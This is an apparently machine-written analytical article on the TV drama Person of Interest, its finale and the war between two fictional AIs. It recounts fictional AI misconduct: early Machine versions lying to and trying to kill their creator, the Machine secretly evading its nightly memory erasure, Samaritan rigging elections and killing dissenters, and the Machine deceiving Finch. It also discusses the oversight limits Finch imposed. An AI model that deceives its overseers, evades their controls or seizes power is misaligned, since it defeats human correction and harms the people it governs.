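# The finale of Person of Interest, "return 0", and the Machine's war with Samaritan

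## The series, its characters and how the war began

*Person of Interest* is an American television drama about a computer system that watches everyone to predict violence. Jonathan Nolan created it, and CBS broadcast its 103 episodes over five seasons, from 22 September 2011 to 21 June 2016. The last episode, "return 0", ends a war between two artificial intelligences, the Machine and Samaritan. A programmer named Harold Finch built the Machine for the US government. A private intelligence company switched on Samaritan and then chose to obey it. The finale was written for viewers who had seen the earlier episodes.

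In the story, Finch and his business partner, Nathan Ingram, build the Machine after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that the government can catch terrorists before they act. The Machine takes in phone calls, emails and camera footage from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic eavesdropping service, and picks out people who are planning to kill. It predicts ordinary murders as well as terrorist attacks. The government calls the terrorist threats "relevant" and sends agents after them, but it calls the rest "irrelevant" and ignores them.

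Finch can't ignore the irrelevant cases and starts working through them in private. He designed the Machine to disclose only the Social Security number of someone about to be involved in a violent crime. He can't tell from the number whether the person is the victim or the killer, and a typical early episode consists of finding out.

Finch (Michael Emerson) is a reclusive billionaire who lives under a string of aliases, mostly the names of birds. His fiancée, Grace, believes he died in the bombing that government agents arranged to kill Ingram and keep the Machine secret. Finch hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former soldier and CIA operative who is homeless in New York and presumed dead, to do the physical work. Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman) is a corrupt police detective whom Reese blackmails into helping, and who becomes honest. For most of the series, nobody tells him where the numbers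 come from. Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) killed people on the government's relevant list without knowing who or what had compiled it, until her employers turned on her.

Root (Amy Acker), whose real name is Samantha Groves, is a hacker who enters the series as a villain obsessed with the Machine. The Machine later makes her its "analog interface", a human it communicates with and speaks through. Finch calls the Machine "it", but Root thinks of it as a person and calls it "she", as later episodes also tend to do.

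Their opponent is John Greer (John Nolan), a former British intelligence officer who runs Decima Technologies. Greer wants something other than humans to rule, and he isn't motivated by money. In Gizmodo's May 2014 interview *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, Nolan traced Greer's outlook to a childhood in the Blitz and a career in the Cold War, which taught him that "humans make terrible rulers".

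### A crime procedural with an AI in it

For the first season or two, most viewers could take the series for a detective show with an unusual informant. PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* describes the pilot as seeming, at first glance, "the quintessence of science-fiction-lite". By the usual account, the series began as a procedural with a new case each week and became a story about AI around its third season.

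Nolan rejects that account. He told Gizmodo that the show "has always been about AI", and recalled someone (the network, according to Gizmodo) asking early in development whether the scripts needed to explain the numbers at all. Greg Plageman, who ran the series with him, insisted they did. Two years later, in TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Reflect on the Drama's Journey*, Nolan said they had been open with CBS from the beginning about making a show about AI, and had gone to CBS because it was good at procedurals. His model was *The X-Files*, which mixed weekly cases with a long story that developed gradually. A broadcast network wanted 22 or 23 episodes a year, and Nolan thought a show that tried to serialize all of them would run out of good story and become a soap opera.

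The Machine appears in the pilot, and Nolan remembers thinking after the fourth episode that the show could survive on standalone cases even if its serialized plans failed. But when The A.V. Club asked him, in *exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world*, whether he had always known that Samaritan was coming, he talked about the show's format and never quite answered.

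As the only hidden intelligence, the Machine could stay in the background and hand out cases, but Samaritan's arrival meant the two would fight. CBS seems to have seen the difference, since Nolan told TV Insider that relations "got a little contentious with Samaritan". He paraphrased the network as saying that one invisible, all-knowing character was fine, but two was asking a lot. Plageman added that Samaritan stayed a season longer than CBS wanted.

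### Greer switches Samaritan on

Arthur Claypool, who had studied with Finch and Ingram at MIT, wrote Samaritan at the NSA as another attempt to solve the problem the Machine was built for. Congress ended his project when the Machine was finished first. In the third season, Decima obtains Samaritan, and Greer then lacks only the government's surveillance feeds.

Greer takes his offer to Ross Garrison, the senator who oversees the Machine. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, Garrison would be willing to buy Samaritan outright, but Greer won't sell. Under his terms, Decima will keep control of Samaritan, pass on whatever the government needs to know, and take the blame for any civil liberties scandal.

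Garrison balks, so Greer stages an attack to persuade him. In "Deus Ex Machina", the finale of season 3 (13 May 2014), a violent anti-surveillance group called Vigilance holds a mock trial of several captives, including Garrison, Finch and a woman known only as Control, who runs the government's side of the Machine. To save the others, Finch admits that he built the Machine. Greer then reveals that he created Vigilance. According to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Finale Recap* (2014), he thinks the Machine has worked so well that people have forgotten how bad things can get, and that a "fresh atrocity" will remind them. He blows up the building with people still inside, Vigilance gets the blame, and Garrison hands over the feeds.

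Meanwhile, Root breaks into the facility that houses Samaritan to install servers that she and her friends have tampered with, though she appears to be there to stop it. The servers will make Samaritan overlook seven people: Root, Shaw, Finch, Reese and three hackers who helped her, but not Fusco. The team had lost its chance to prevent Samaritan altogether some episodes earlier, when it refused to kill a politician whose death the Machine had called for. Root tells Finch it was "never about winning". When Samaritan comes online, it asks Greer for instructions, and Greer asks what its commands are for *them*.

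Season 4 follows the team in hiding. The blind spot protects the seven only while they keep to their new identities, so Reese works as a homicide detective, Shaw has a job in a department store, and Finch poses as an academic. They meet in an abandoned subway station and go on saving people, because the numbers keep coming. Meanwhile, Samaritan rigs New York's election for governor and runs experiments on human behaviour in a small town upstate.

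Samaritan then tries to draw the Machine into the open. In the episode "The Cold War", it suppresses crime across New York for a day, and when the Machine still won't talk, it lets crime surge. The two systems then talk through human speakers, Root for the Machine and a young boy for Samaritan, but reach no agreement. Samaritan responds by crashing the stock market. The team breaks into the exchange to stop the crash. Shaw stays behind under fire so the others can escape, and Samaritan's operatives capture her alive.

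### The correction and the briefcase

Samaritan does not know where the Machine is until "Asylum", the second-to-last episode of the season, when Samaritan's operatives capture Finch and Root and the Machine reveals its location in exchange for their lives. The Machine has spread itself across the national power grid, in boxes on electricity poles. In "YHWH" (5 May 2015), Samaritan starts destroying the boxes with power surges and blackouts.

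In the same episode, Samaritan carries out what its people call the correction, the quiet removal of everyone it counts as an obstacle. TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections, The 'Terrifying Dystopia'* reports Greer's terms for these people, including "disruptors, outliers" and "grit in the gears". Samaritan's gunmen kill Dominic, a gang leader, and Grice, one of Control's agents. They also shoot Carl Elias, an older crime boss who has sometimes helped Finch. Control, who by now distrusts the system she nominally runs, has found signs of a plot to bomb the Supreme Court. When she confronts Greer, she discovers that there is no bomb and that the correction is the real operation. The plot was a test of her loyalty, which she has failed, and Greer has her taken away.

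Viewers never learn how many others die or how Samaritan chose them. The A.V. Club's review of the episode counted this as a weakness. Nolan's remarks to TVLine suggest that he wanted it vague, because he was frightened by a form of control that nobody living under it would notice. Recaps from that week are unreliable about the casualties. The A.V. Club's review treats Elias as dead, and Plageman would neither confirm nor deny it, but Elias survives and stays hidden for much of the following season.

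Meanwhile, Finch and Root need somewhere to store the Machine. Caleb Phipps, a young programmer Finch was once kind to, gives them a compression algorithm and a set of memory chips. They take these to a substation in Brooklyn where the last of the Machine has gathered, and copy its core code into a briefcase, using bags of ice to keep the chips cool. Reese holds off Samaritan's operatives while the Machine guides him moment by moment through an earpiece, which the series calls god mode.

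The team carries out only a fragment of the Machine. Nolan compared it to a strand of DNA from which they would have to regrow the whole organism, and asked, "Will it be the same Machine when you turn it back on?"

### Why the last season had 13 episodes

In the same interview, Nolan said he and Plageman had no plans to stop after a fifth season. Days later, CBS renewed the series for 13 episodes instead of the usual 22 or 23, then waited almost a year to air them.

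CBS cancelled *Person of Interest* largely because it didn't own the show. Warner Bros. produced and owned it, and by the mid-2010s much of the money in a successful drama came from sales to streaming services and foreign channels. Les Moonves, then head of CBS, told a conference in May 2016 that the network had only broken even on the show because it had to share the proceeds with Warner Bros., according to a TVLine article on the cancellation (Fisher, 2026). MESA reported that at the same event Moonves compared it with *Elementary*, a detective drama that CBS owned outright. *Elementary* had made about $80 million in a year, and CBS renewed it.

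Fisher also writes that CBS ended the series while its ratings were still hot, which is generous. Same-night viewership fell from 13.3 million for the first episode to 8.2 million for "YHWH", the lowest figure for any of its season finales up to then. CBS might well have kept the show despite that decline if it had owned it, but it didn't, and it was only breaking even on it.

The writers had to guess whether the season would be the last, because CBS confirmed it only months after filming had finished. Nolan told TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Talk Creative Freedom in the Final Season* that they "read the writing on the wall" and wrote a proper ending in case they needed one. Plageman said that the short order freed them to tell one continuous story. But Nolan said in TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets, Including Cut 'Reunion' Scene* (2016) that the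 network still wouldn't allow a fully serialized season, and that they had so little room that they had to leave some storylines alone, including Control's. The season partly fits both accounts, since it still stops for cases of the week but the war moves very fast in between.

### The Machine rebuilt, and Root's death

In "B.S.O.D." (3 May 2016), the team is on the run and the briefcase is losing power. Back in the subway station, the Machine begins to decompress on its own, overloading the electrics and starting a fire that damages the chips. Finch thinks he has lost it. Reese and Root return with 300 stolen PlayStation 3 consoles, which the team wires together into a makeshift supercomputer. Reese cools it with liquid nitrogen while Finch loads what is left of the Machine. Finch asks, "Can you see me?", and after a few seconds code begins to fill the screen.

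At first, it is not the same Machine. In the next episode, "SNAFU", it can't tell the past from the present or judge an act of violence by its circumstances. It concludes from its own team's records that they are dangerous, locks Finch and Root out, and sends an amateur assassin after Reese. Finch has to change its mind. It also produces a batch of 30 numbers, most of which look like errors. One belongs to an ex-convict named Jeff Blackwell. The team checks and dismisses him, and Samaritan recruits him.

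The Machine is badly outmatched even in working order. Finch and Root put small copies of both systems inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and let them fight. Samaritan's copy wins every one of billions of rounds. Outside the cage, Samaritan engineers a flu outbreak so that the authorities will order mass vaccination, which will give it everyone's DNA. Root keeps asking Finch to lift the Machine's restrictions and let it fight back, but he keeps refusing.

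Shaw escapes and returns home. Samaritan has run her through thousands of simulated escapes to try to make her lead it to the Machine, so she can't be sure that this one is real. Reese and Finch finally tell Fusco what he has been working for, and the whole team is together for one evening.

The 100th episode, "The Day the World Went Away", aired on 31 May 2016. As TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses on Finch's New Mindset, Root's Evolution* explains, Finch gives the team away by returning to the coffee house where he took Grace on their first date. Samaritan, which can search old surveillance footage, makes the connection. The Machine issues Finch's number, and Elias dies protecting him. Samaritan's agents hold Finch briefly, and Greer tells him that he will end up working for Samaritan. The team then rescues Finch, and Root drives him away. He still won't unleash the Machine, though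 he has agreed to let it choose a voice. Blackwell fires at Finch, and Root takes the bullet for him, according to TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 10*.

The police arrest Finch, and an ambulance takes Root to hospital. In custody, Finch addresses the nearest camera, knowing that Samaritan is watching. He says he has lived by a set of rules for years and is going to abandon them and kill Samaritan. Then a telephone rings in the station, and he hears Root's voice. The speaker is the Machine, which has chosen her voice as its own, and Root is dead. The Machine opens the cells, and Finch walks out in the confusion.

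Reese and Shaw arrive too late to find him. In Showbiz Junkies' recap, Fusco calls from the hospital with the news about Root, and Shaw asks why the Machine sent them Finch's number instead of Root's. Reese realizes that a number can belong to a victim or a killer, and that this time the Machine was worried about what Finch would do.

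## How Finch limited and taught the Machine, and how Samaritan differed

Several of the rules Finch gives up after Root's death are ones he imposed on the Machine. He feared both what people would do with a system that watches everyone and the system itself.

### The safeguards

The Machine gives out only a Social Security number, though it has far more information about a coming murder. Finch made it withhold the rest because he trusted nobody with that much surveillance, himself included, as the science-fiction writer Peter Watts explained in a 2015 blog post. An official who receives only the number learns nothing he could use against a rival. For national security threats, the Machine puts the number into FBI or NSA reports, and most people who act on it assume it came from an ordinary intelligence source, according to the Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*.

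People misread the numbers because the Machine sends them without explanation. In the season 3 episode "4C", the government receives the number of a witness named Owen Matthews, concludes that his testimony would embarrass the country, and sends its own assassins after him. The Machine had foreseen that another killer would crash the airliner Matthews was on. A sentence of explanation might have prevented the mistake, but the Machine instead has to change Reese's travel booking to get him onto the plane.

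Finch also designed the Machine so that, under normal conditions, nobody can alter it without physically reaching its hardware, because a hacker could use any remote connection to take control. The Machine repairs and updates itself, and the government, which bought it for a dollar, can't tell it whom to look for. But this also means nobody can easily help it when something goes wrong. In season 2, Decima infects it with a virus, the numbers come late or not at all, and people die. Finch had prepared for such an attack. If the Machine has to reset completely, it calls a payphone in the New York Public Library and gives whoever answers full control for 24 hours, and Decima wrote the virus to trigger that call.

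The Machine deletes the day's irrelevant numbers at midnight. Ingram hated this and secretly built a back door to receive them. Finch discovered the back door in 2010, told Ingram they shouldn't play God, and shut it off. Ingram's own number came up soon after, but nobody saw it. Finch turned the back door on again after Ingram's death, and it supplies the cases for the rest of the series.

The Machine also erases its memory every night and rebuilds itself 1.618 seconds later, with only its core code and the relevant numbers. Finch wanted to stop it from developing a self. In flashbacks to 2006, Ingram calls the erasure cruel because "memories make us who we are". Finch answers that a Machine that outgrew its code would be an "existential risk humanity cannot afford".

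The erasure didn't work. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* recounts that the Machine set up a company, printed out its encrypted memories every night, and paid people it had hired online to type them back in during the day. None of the typists knew what the strings of characters were for. Finch learned of this only when he and Root broke into the office.

Finch had reasons to worry about a Machine that kept secrets. The season 4 episode "Prophets" shows three earlier versions. In October 2001, Finch finds code that he didn't write, and the first tells him that he did. In November, a later version breaks into Ingram's computer and ignores Finch's commands until he pulls the plug. On New Year's Eve, another starts a fire in a server and tries to suffocate him. Finch built 43 versions. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5* quotes him as saying that only one never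 tried to trick or kill him, and that he "could only bring it to heel by crippling it".

Discarding the other 42 versions is the most obviously sensible of the safeguards, but Finch could only discard the ones he caught. A version that lied well enough would have survived. He seems to know this, since he says in the same speech that "we don't understand the Machine at all". The shutdowns also cause trouble later, when the rebuilt Machine turns on its own team in season 5 partly because it is reliving all 42 of them.

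### Root's objection

When Root learns that Finch erased the Machine's memory every night, she says, "You killed it every night." She thinks the Machine is alive, and its behavior supports her view. It had looked after Finch, even arranging for him to meet Grace, and it found a way to preserve its memory despite the erasures. Gizmodo's reviewer came to agree that she had good reason to be angry. Root later adds the practical argument that a Machine unable to fight back will lose to Samaritan.

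In the 2001 flashbacks in "Prophets", Finch tells Ingram that he has to "constrain it, control it, or one day it will control us". By 2014, the Machine has its memory back and can speak through Root, which Finch says terrifies him. Root tells him that the difference between the Machine and Samaritan is Finch himself, in lines picked out by the television reviewer sunbunny (2014). Finch thinks the Machine is safe because he restricted it, while Root thinks he brought it up well, which would mean the restrictions only hurt it.

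The typists are evidence for both views. Finch was afraid of a system that would secretly get around a restriction on its own mind, but the Machine had gone on saving people while keeping its memories without his knowledge. Finch eventually relaxes some of his limits when he rebuilds the Machine. He leaves out the nightly erasure and makes it an open system, so the team can ask it questions, though he closes it again before Root's death.

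### The chess lesson and "If-Then-Else"

Finch's teaching began years before he introduced the erasure. "If-Then-Else" (6 January 2015), written by Denise Thé, returns to 2003, when he sits alone at a chessboard in Battery Park and the Machine sends its moves to his phone. A fan transcript, *Harold imparts advice to an Artificial Intelligence in its infancy*, preserves both of the main scenes. In the first, the Machine can't decide how to open. Finch explains that chess has more possible games than the universe has atoms, so even the Machine can't foresee them all, but it also has endless ways to repair a mistake. He tells it to relax and play. The Machine moves a pawn one square, a poor opening.

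By the end of the afternoon the Machine plays chess like a grandmaster and wants another game, but Finch refuses. He says he doesn't enjoy chess because it comes from a brutal age when everyone believed that some people were worth more than others. He tells the Machine that "real people aren't pieces" and that it can't assign more value to some of them than to others. He adds "Not to me", presumably because he has noticed that it favours him. People, he says, are "not a thing that you can sacrifice". He asks the Machine to remember this if it remembers nothing else. Three years later he makes it forget everything each night, though the lesson presumably survived in the core code.

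In the present, Samaritan's operatives have trapped Finch, Root, Reese and Fusco in a break room under the New York Stock Exchange. They have to install software to stop the crash, then escape alive. Shaw is on a subway train, trying to get the exchange's security codes, when a suicidal passenger named Gary reveals he is wearing a bomb. The Machine has seconds to advise them, and most of the episode takes place inside its simulations.

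The Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else* gives the option numbers shown on screen. In option 336,742, Finch and Root go to the server room while Reese and Fusco deal with the elevator. Finch is killed, and the market collapses. Option 506,738 swaps the pairs, but Reese and Root die and the market collapses again. Shaw shoots Gary in both. In option 833,333, the four stay together and Shaw talks Gary down. By then the Machine has so little time that it simulates only summaries of what people will say, such as "Coolly delivered sadistic warning" for Reese.

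The Machine chooses that plan, although it puts the team's chance of surviving the fight for the elevator at 2.07 per cent. The figure rises to 22.48 per cent when Shaw arrives with explosives. The elevator then fails, and Shaw gets out to press the override button.

The Machine can make choices like these and still, up to a point, refuse to rank lives. It has to rank plans, but it can do that by counting the deaths in each one, without deciding that Finch is worth more than Fusco. According to the wiki, the Machine rejects the first plan because it needs Finch to operate, and the second because it needs Root to communicate and Reese to carry out the mission. That would mean valuing people for their usefulness, much as a chess player values a queen. But this is a fan's interpretation of the simulations, and Finch's lesson doesn't depend on it.

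Giving every life the same value causes a deeper problem, because five lives are then worth more than one, and sooner or later the sum will favour killing somebody. The A.V. Club's review of the episode includes both ideas, that every piece has equal value and that the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few, but does not discuss the tension between them. Finch avoids the problem by teaching the Machine a second rule, that nobody may be sacrificed. The Machine can follow both rules in "If-Then-Else" because the people in danger have volunteered. It asks them to take a terrible risk, and Shaw decides for herself to leave the elevator.

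Keeping to both rules still puts the Machine at a disadvantage. *A Machine's Gotta Have A Code*, a viewer's essay published by Crooks and Liars in 2015, pointed out that the Machine could have let the market crash and concentrated on its friends, or told them to use grenades on everyone in the way. The essay argued that because the Machine works within ethical limits, it can't always win.

### The congressman

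The two rules conflict in "Death Benefit" (15 April 2014), which had aired nine months earlier. The Machine sends the number of Congressman Roger McCourt. Finch and Reese assume that someone wants to kill him, and Reese poses as a Secret Service agent to protect him. They eventually find that Decima's men have been guarding McCourt, who is getting stock tips in exchange for pushing through the legislation Greer needs. Reese realizes that Decima is guarding McCourt against them, and that the Machine wants them to kill him.

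The Machine never tells them to kill McCourt, because it sends Finch only a number. Finch concedes that it might ask for a death if that would save far more lives. They try to talk McCourt out of the deal and then to buy him out, but he refuses because he believes he is protecting the country.

A MetaFilter recap gives a long account of the argument that follows. Finch says he didn't build the Machine to kill people. Reese points out that the government has been killing people on its list for years. Finch answers that McCourt is corrupt but not a terrorist. Shaw says that she has come to like saving lives, and that trusting the Machine seems the best way to keep doing that. Reese reminds them that friends have died because they held back before. Finch won't agree, whatever the consequences, and Reese goes into McCourt's room with his gun drawn. When the police arrive, they find McCourt alive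 on the couch.

McCourt then clears the way for a 24-hour test of Samaritan, which Greer uses to hunt for Finch. Root later argues that killing McCourt would have prevented everything that followed. Doux Reviews (2014), a television review site, counted dozens of innocent dead by the end of that season and left open whether the team had chosen rightly. The count is much higher by the end of the series. If McCourt's death would have stopped Greer, the Machine was right that it would save more lives than it took. But that is a large assumption, because Greer was prepared to blow up a building for those feeds and could have bought another congressman.

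The Machine had already heard Finch's lesson about sacrifice when it asked the team to kill McCourt, so either it hadn't fully learned the lesson or it had learned it as a calculation about how many lives to save. McCourt survived because Finch had restricted the Machine to giving out numbers. Finch did this to keep people from abusing what the Machine knew, but it also meant that a human had to decide what to do about each number, and this time the team refused to do what the Machine wanted.

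### Samaritan

Claypool built Samaritan in much the same way as Finch built the Machine. He repeatedly forced it to delete parts of its own code and repair itself, which Gizmodo compared to Finch's erasures. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*, he went through 360,000 iterations to get one that ran for 30 seconds, and the government shut the project down the next day. The Crooks and Liars essay attributed the difference between the two systems to what their makers taught them. According to the essay, Claypool hardly had time to teach Samaritan anything.

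He had designed Samaritan as an open system, which the government would have preferred because it could have chosen the targets. The Machine gives a number, while Samaritan's display shows a threat's name, position and phone, Samaritan's conclusions about the person, and a recommended course of action. Anyone who controlled Samaritan would have the power that Finch wanted to keep from everyone.

But when Finch tells Greer it is hubris to think he could control Samaritan, Greer replies that he never intended to, and he gives Samaritan the authority its design reserved for an operator. Samaritan freely interprets its two standing mandates, to eliminate threats to national security and threats to its own survival, and it also pursues its own aims. Near the end, it tells Finch that it doesn't want to wipe out or enslave humanity, only to arrange the world so that people live as efficiently as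 possible, but it removes those who refuse.

Samaritan's categories fit that aim. While the Machine tries to establish whether somebody is about to kill or be killed, Samaritan sorts people into threats, deviants and assets, and someone can be a deviant merely by departing from social norms. It also uses people in the way Finch warned against. In "Prophets", it wants to kill a political pollster who has noticed that the election results make no sense, so it picks out an unstable man and gets him fired so that he will go on a killing spree that would hide the murder.

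### Their argument in "The Cold War"

In "The Cold War" (16 December 2014), Samaritan creates a day without crime. The trains run well too, but Samaritan keeps the peace partly by executing guilty people without trial. Reese goes to stop a woman from killing her abusive husband, but one of Samaritan's agents has already killed him with an insulin overdose that looks like an accident. During the chaos that follows the day without crime, Samaritan publishes the names of people in witness protection. Doux Reviews wondered why a system that could start a nuclear war was bothering with abusive husbands. Samaritan seems to want to show the Machine what life under Samaritan's rule would be like.

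When the two systems finally talk, the Machine says it was built with "a moral code" and Samaritan wasn't. Samaritan answers that it has seen that code waver. Finch's own doubts support that claim. Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night's Person Of Interest* recounts that earlier in the episode, he uses the congressman to argue that no AI this powerful can be relied on to stay benevolent. Shaw reminds him that she used to kill people based on the Machine's information, and that he built it for that purpose.

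In the Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*, Samaritan says that people "need structure, lest they wind up destroying themselves". It believes that free will leads to ideology, and ideology to killing. It does not want to exterminate people, because both machines depend on the information they generate. The Machine replies that the world belongs to human beings. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap*, Samaritan says that people will now need to believe only in Samaritan, "For I am a god", and the Machine has by then learned that there is "little difference between gods and monsters".

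The Machine has the better principles, but it says little about the wars Samaritan brings up. It never shows that people left to themselves will do well. It thinks they have a right to try, and that Samaritan took that right away during its day of order, which included executions.

In io9's *Forget Skynet* (January 2015), Plageman said that he and Nolan decided to create two AIs, one that is moral and one "which may not be at all", because nobody knows whether an AI will have a sense of morality or sympathy for humans. Nolan objected to imagining the arrival of AI as a single event. He said that life on Earth appeared in an explosion of different forms, and that AI might do the same. Plageman also thought the Machine might be able to crash a market or abolish crime for a day, as Samaritan had, but that it "wasn't originally coded" to do such things and might decide against it.

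### What the Machine does without its limits

By the time Root dies, the Machine's memory is no longer erased each night, and she has secretly given it the means to defend itself, which will work only if Finch activates them. After her death, while the police are holding him, Finch finally lets the Machine do what it must. It answers, as TV Insider reported, "You created me; I can do anything you want me to." Nolan said in the same article that the writers didn't mean Finch's philosophy had been wrong all along, only that events had challenged it.

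The freed Machine talks to the team whenever it likes, in Root's voice, yet it still sends the numbers by payphone. According to TV Tropes' *Season 5, Episode 11*, it complains to Finch that it can save a few people from murder but can't stop the self-destructive behaviour that leads to murder, and that its restraints keep it from changing anything that matters. This is close to Samaritan's view of people, but the Machine doesn't act on it. Later, when it could release the virus that will destroy Samaritan, it leaves the decision to Finch, according to the Person of Interest Wiki.

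The limits Finch has lifted can't explain this restraint, so Root was right that the Machine didn't need all of them to behave decently. Finch's teaching is the most likely explanation, but he had also discarded 42 versions before he taught this one chess, so he may simply have kept one that was disposed to care about people. The Machine still isn't perfectly honest with him. In the finale it deceives him to save his life, even though he had shut down its first version for lying.

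The Machine is also free for only the final three episodes, and Finch is in contact with it for much of that time. In the park, he had warned it that one day he would be gone and it would have no one to talk to, but this never happens to the original Machine.

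## How the war ends, step by step

Once Finch is out of custody, in the episode "Synecdoche", he steals ICE-9, a computer virus that the US Department of Defense developed, from an air force base in San Antonio. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *ICE-9 Virus*, the name comes from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a crystal of "ice-nine" freezes any water it touches. The virus spreads to almost any computer it can reach over a network, and it will destroy the Machine along with Samaritan. Nolan called it the "nuclear" option when TVLine asked why Finch hadn't brought it up sooner.

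### A world without the Machine

In ".exe" (14 June 2016), Finch adds a module that helps ICE-9 spread and a spoken password that activates it. He then gets into the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, where Samaritan runs. Along the way, the Machine asks whether he has thought through what he is about to do and offers to show him what would have happened if he had never built it.

TVmaze's *exe Recap* describes these simulations. In the first, Ingram is alive and Finch is uninjured, but Finch works all the time and has never met Grace. Joss Carter, a detective and friend of the team who died in season 3, is alive too. Fusco drinks and has left the police. Shaw still kills for the government and shoots an analyst who has noticed illegal surveillance. Reese gets home in time to save Jessica, the woman he loved, from her husband, but what she sees in Reese frightens her, and she turns him away.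 He kills himself a few months later.

Before Finch can say the password, Samaritan's men take him to Greer, who offers to spare the Machine. Greer says Samaritan doesn't want to destroy the only other one of its kind. He warns of a coming "Great Filter", a catastrophe that few civilizations survive, and says Samaritan is building an ark. He adds that if Finch destroys Samaritan, another superintelligence will appear sooner or later. Finch answers that nobody will ever know whether Samaritan cares about human lives, so he will never cede control to it.

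Greer was really trying to find out whether the Machine knows the password. He reasons that Finch, who won't cede control, wouldn't have trusted the Machine with it, so killing Finch will stop the virus. Samaritan seals the two men in a room and cuts off their oxygen, and Greer suffocates. The building's copper mesh had blocked the Machine's signal, but Reese and Shaw have plugged in a modem from the NSA's evidence store, and the Machine sends the door code to Finch's phone just in time to save him.

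After helping Reese and Shaw escape, Finch still hesitates. He tells the Machine that the world it showed him was just different, neither better nor worse. That seems fair, since Ingram and Carter are alive in it. The Machine then shows him one last simulation, in which Root works for Greer and nobody opposes Samaritan. This fits the earlier story, in which Congress dropped Samaritan only when the Machine was finished first. But Finch can't check any of it, and the Machine has kept its most persuasive simulation for last. The Machine is arguing for its own destruction, though, which is the best reason to trust it.

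At the final screen, the Machine tells Finch that the password has eight letters and that the decision is his. The Machine already knew the password and could have imitated Finch's voice, so Greer died because he wrongly guessed that only Finch could start the virus. Finch gives the password, "Dashwood", and the virus starts to spread.

### From the graveyard to the vault

"return 0" opens near the end of its story, with Finch bleeding on a Manhattan rooftop. The Machine can't tell whether it is talking to him or remembering him. Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 513* puts this scene at 6:45 on a Tuesday morning, and the story then goes back to Monday evening.

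By Monday evening, both systems are failing. Samaritan's agents dig up Root's body to get the implant the Machine used to speak to her through, and the implant leads them to the team's identities and the subway station. They attack Shaw at the grave, but she gets away in a hearse. Samaritan also exposes Reese to his police lieutenant, and officers it has bribed drive him and Fusco to the river to shoot them. The Machine has hired snipers through a company it controls, and they kill the officers first.

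Back at the station, the team learns that ICE-9 won't be enough because Samaritan has a copy of itself on an air-gapped server in the vault of the Federal Reserve Bank in New York. The Machine has asked Shaw to copy its core code. She and Fusco stay to defend the station while Finch and Reese go to the vault.

Finch gets into the bank by telling a guard that his briefcase holds a nuclear bomb connected to his heartbeat. He infects the server while Reese fights off Samaritan's agents, one of whom shoots Finch in the stomach. Samaritan starts sending out compressed copies of itself, and Finch catches and infects all but one. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, that copy escapes through Finch's laptop, which would explain how a server with no outside connection could send anything, but would also mean that Finch let it out.

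The Machine telephones the vault and explains that Samaritan's escaped copy is using an antenna on a Midtown building to reach a Russian satellite. It can wait there until people clear up the virus, then return. Somebody has to use the same antenna to send a copy of the Machine after it when the satellite passes overhead in 18 minutes. But Samaritan is going to destroy the building with a Navy cruise missile, and whoever goes there will die. Finch objects that the Machine never won a simulated fight with Samaritan. According to TVmaze's *return 0 Recap*, the Machine replies that it doesn't have the option of losing.

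### The wrong roof

Finch locks Reese in the vault, says he hadn't expected to gain such a good friend, and leaves with a briefcase. In Times Square, Samaritan takes over the advertising screens and shows Finch images of people tearing one another apart. It says it can save them and asks whether this is his decision to make. Finch says it isn't, but he's making it anyway.

Samaritan's agents have now attacked the station. Shaw and Fusco blow open a tunnel and escape in an old subway car, but Blackwell jumps aboard and shoots Shaw in the arm before Fusco overpowers him. Shaw recognizes Blackwell's gun as the one that killed Root. The Machine, which has little time left, tells her that this doesn't matter. It also passes on something Root had wanted to say, that if Shaw were a shape, she would be an arrow. When the train stops, Blackwell stabs Fusco and runs.

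Finch reaches a roof at sunrise, although it was dark when he left the vault and he had only 18 minutes. He asks whether he's in the right place, and the Machine says he is where he's supposed to be. Then he realizes that the antenna is on the building across the street, and that Reese is there. The Machine had let Reese out of the vault. TV Tropes' *Person Of Interest S 05 E 13* points out that Reese took suspiciously long to pack the briefcases because he was moving the Machine's copy out of the one Finch would carry.

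Reese explains that he and the Machine agreed long ago to protect Finch whatever happened. Nolan said in TV Insider's *The ‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on the Series Finale’s Farewells* (2016) that he thought they made the deal "relatively early on".

Reese starts the upload and holds off Samaritan's agents with a pistol while the Machine directs his fire. He tells Finch that saving one life at a time used to seem like an anticlimax, but that one life is enough if it's the right one. Reese smiles when he sees Finch finally leave. The upload finishes just before the agents shoot Reese down, and then the missile hits.

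### Why the Machine wins this time

On the satellite, the Machine's copy attacks Samaritan's copy as it starts up, and destroys it. The result is surprising after all the fights the Machine had lost in the Faraday cage.

The Machine has to win, which gives it a reason to try hard but doesn't make it stronger. The A.V. Club's *The moment that truly matters is Person Of Interest’s last episode* suggests that Samaritan lacked desperation and any understanding of people as individuals. But it's hard to see how understanding people would help in a fight between two programs on a satellite.

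A better explanation, from TV Tropes, is that Root gave the Machine defences it didn't have during the simulations. But the Machine doesn't mention them when Finch reminds it of its losses, so viewers have to remember them.

In an IGN interview, Nolan responded to a question about the reversal by saying that the simulations had partly served as training (Fowler and Goldman, 2016). He compared the two copies to champions fighting for whole armies, and said that once both systems had been reduced to their essence, the Machine was bound to win. Plageman added that the virus had put the two systems on a more equal footing.

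The small size of the copies doesn't fully explain why the Machine won on the satellite, because the copies in the cage were small too, and the Machine lost there. The ICE-9 virus can't have weakened Samaritan's copy on the satellite either, because that copy escaped uninfected. But the virus had destroyed nearly everything else Samaritan had. Without it, Samaritan could have lost on the satellite and carried on everywhere else.

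Finch and Reese therefore contribute most to winning the war. Samaritan's plan to destroy the antenna is sound, but its missile arrives slightly too late. According to TVmaze, the satellite is in range for only about three minutes before the missile hits, and Reese keeps the agents away from the antenna long enough for the Machine's upload to finish.

### What the Machine learned about death

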